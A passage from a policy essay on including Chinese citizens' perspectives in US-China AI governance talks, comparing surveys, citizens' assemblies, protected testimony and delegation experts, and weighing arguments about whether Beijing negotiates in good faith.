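Curato and colleagues took unusual care to protect the identities of the Global Assembly members they interviewed. They identified members only by world region, and they withheld the names of interviewers who worked in members' first languages because those names would have revealed the members' countries.

The UN's 2022 assessment of abuses in Xinjiang is a more serious precedent. Its investigators interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities there, and published their accounts anonymously. This made the evidence public, but Beijing rejected the assessment, and that October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating it.

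This work mostly takes time from careful interviewers, translators and security specialists. The worst failure is a leak, which nobody can undo. A less obvious failure is treating exiles as typical of people in China, when they may have left because they were unusually critical. Their evidence is best for showing that a particular harm occurs, while a survey is better for estimating how many people object to it.

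### How the options compare

| Option | Participants' safety | Independence | Breadth | Can anyone present commit the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in delegations | High if they keep to technical matters | Low | Very narrow | Yes, the officials beside them |
| Company incident line | Fairly high with official consent | Low to moderate | Very narrow | No, but companies can fix their own models |
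| Commissioned survey | High if truly anonymous | Moderate; officials can remove questions | Very broad | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Moderate; depends on the subject | Low if officials run it, and riskier if they don't | Broad, but misses small groups | Only if officials promise in advance |
| Seats at the UN and in WAICO | High for official unions, low for critics | Mostly low | Moderate | Yes, government delegates |
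| Protected evidence | High until a leak, then very low | High | Narrow and hard to measure | No |

The options work better together. A survey can show how common a worry is, protected evidence can cover what the survey had to leave out, and engineers in the delegation can say whether a proposed remedy would work. The company line solves a different problem and can start before the others. A citizens' assembly is the most expensive option and the easiest to stage-manage, so it makes sense only once some government has promised to respond to its recommendations.

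### Would any of this change an agreement?

Governments make binding agreements, and a citizens' panel cannot order a company to stop training a model or to let inspectors into a data centre. Adding participants also means more delays, leaks and demands that no government will meet. In a one-party state, popular support may not even determine whether an agreement lasts.

Governments sign international agreements, but that doesn't settle whom they should hear from first. In Zeguo, officials set the budget and the options, residents chose among them, and the legislature approved the result. A government could similarly promise to respond in writing to a panel's recommendations and still make the final decision itself. Before the Geneva dialogue, most groups outside government named safety as their top priority, so wider input might also shift the agenda towards it. But there is no example of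 Beijing letting citizens influence a decision on chips or weapons.

Beijing could also reasonably complain of interference if foreigners chose who spoke for China. Washington would be very unlikely to let a Chinese foundation choose Americans to take part in arms talks. Beijing could respond to the interference by ending the talks or by punishing the people chosen, even though the idea wasn't theirs.

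Beijing seems to object less to lotteries than to foreign control of them. *Public Consultation Through Deliberation in China* describes Zeguo's poll as the first that a government had run itself and then put into practice, yet foreign academics helped to design it. In 2008 Study Times, the newspaper of the Party's main training school, published an article praising random selection as fair. Beijing is therefore most likely to accept an arrangement in which a Chinese institution runs the draw using a published method, foreign observers watch, and an American panel answers the same questions under the same rules. This would be less insulting to Beijing, but would give the authorities more chances to influence the process.

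A carefully chosen group of optimistic citizens could give a government's position false legitimacy by making it look popular, and foreign organisers would have helped. Jiang openly described how officials in Zeguo benefited: "I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back". Fishkin and colleagues concede that such polls might hold back democracy by making existing institutions more legitimate, but they leave the question open.

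Organisers can reduce the danger by publishing how they chose people, who refused, which subjects officials excluded and how the minority voted. They can also avoid calling anyone a representative of the Chinese people. If officials insist on choosing every member and approving every question, organisers should cancel the panel, because publishing a fake result would mislead more people than publishing nothing.

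Some American analysts think bringing in more Chinese voices would not help because Beijing will not negotiate in good faith whoever attends. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the White House under Biden, argues this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks Beijing mainly wants to close an American lead of about eight months and sees talks as a way to loosen chip controls. He also argues that China has a poor record on arms control and that its leaders never had a shock like the Cuban missile crisis to teach them the value of restraint. He thinks China would probably break an AI agreement because nobody could verify compliance. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months, and only then expect serious concessions.

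Kimmel accepts much of this. Both governments may want talks for show, and a 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets online soon failed, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge its intent. But he argues that some risks threaten both countries enough to make cooperation worthwhile. McGuire himself agrees that both would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, and would permit a dialogue limited to safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials tell Chow (2026) that meetings also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which is useful even if Beijing concedes nothing.

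Adding people to the Chinese side would not answer McGuire's main point, because a delegation with better engineers would still follow Beijing's instructions. His argument is strongest against relying on promises that nobody can check. It is much weaker against surveys, protected evidence and an incident line between companies, which can be useful even if Beijing does not act in good faith, though most of them need its permission.
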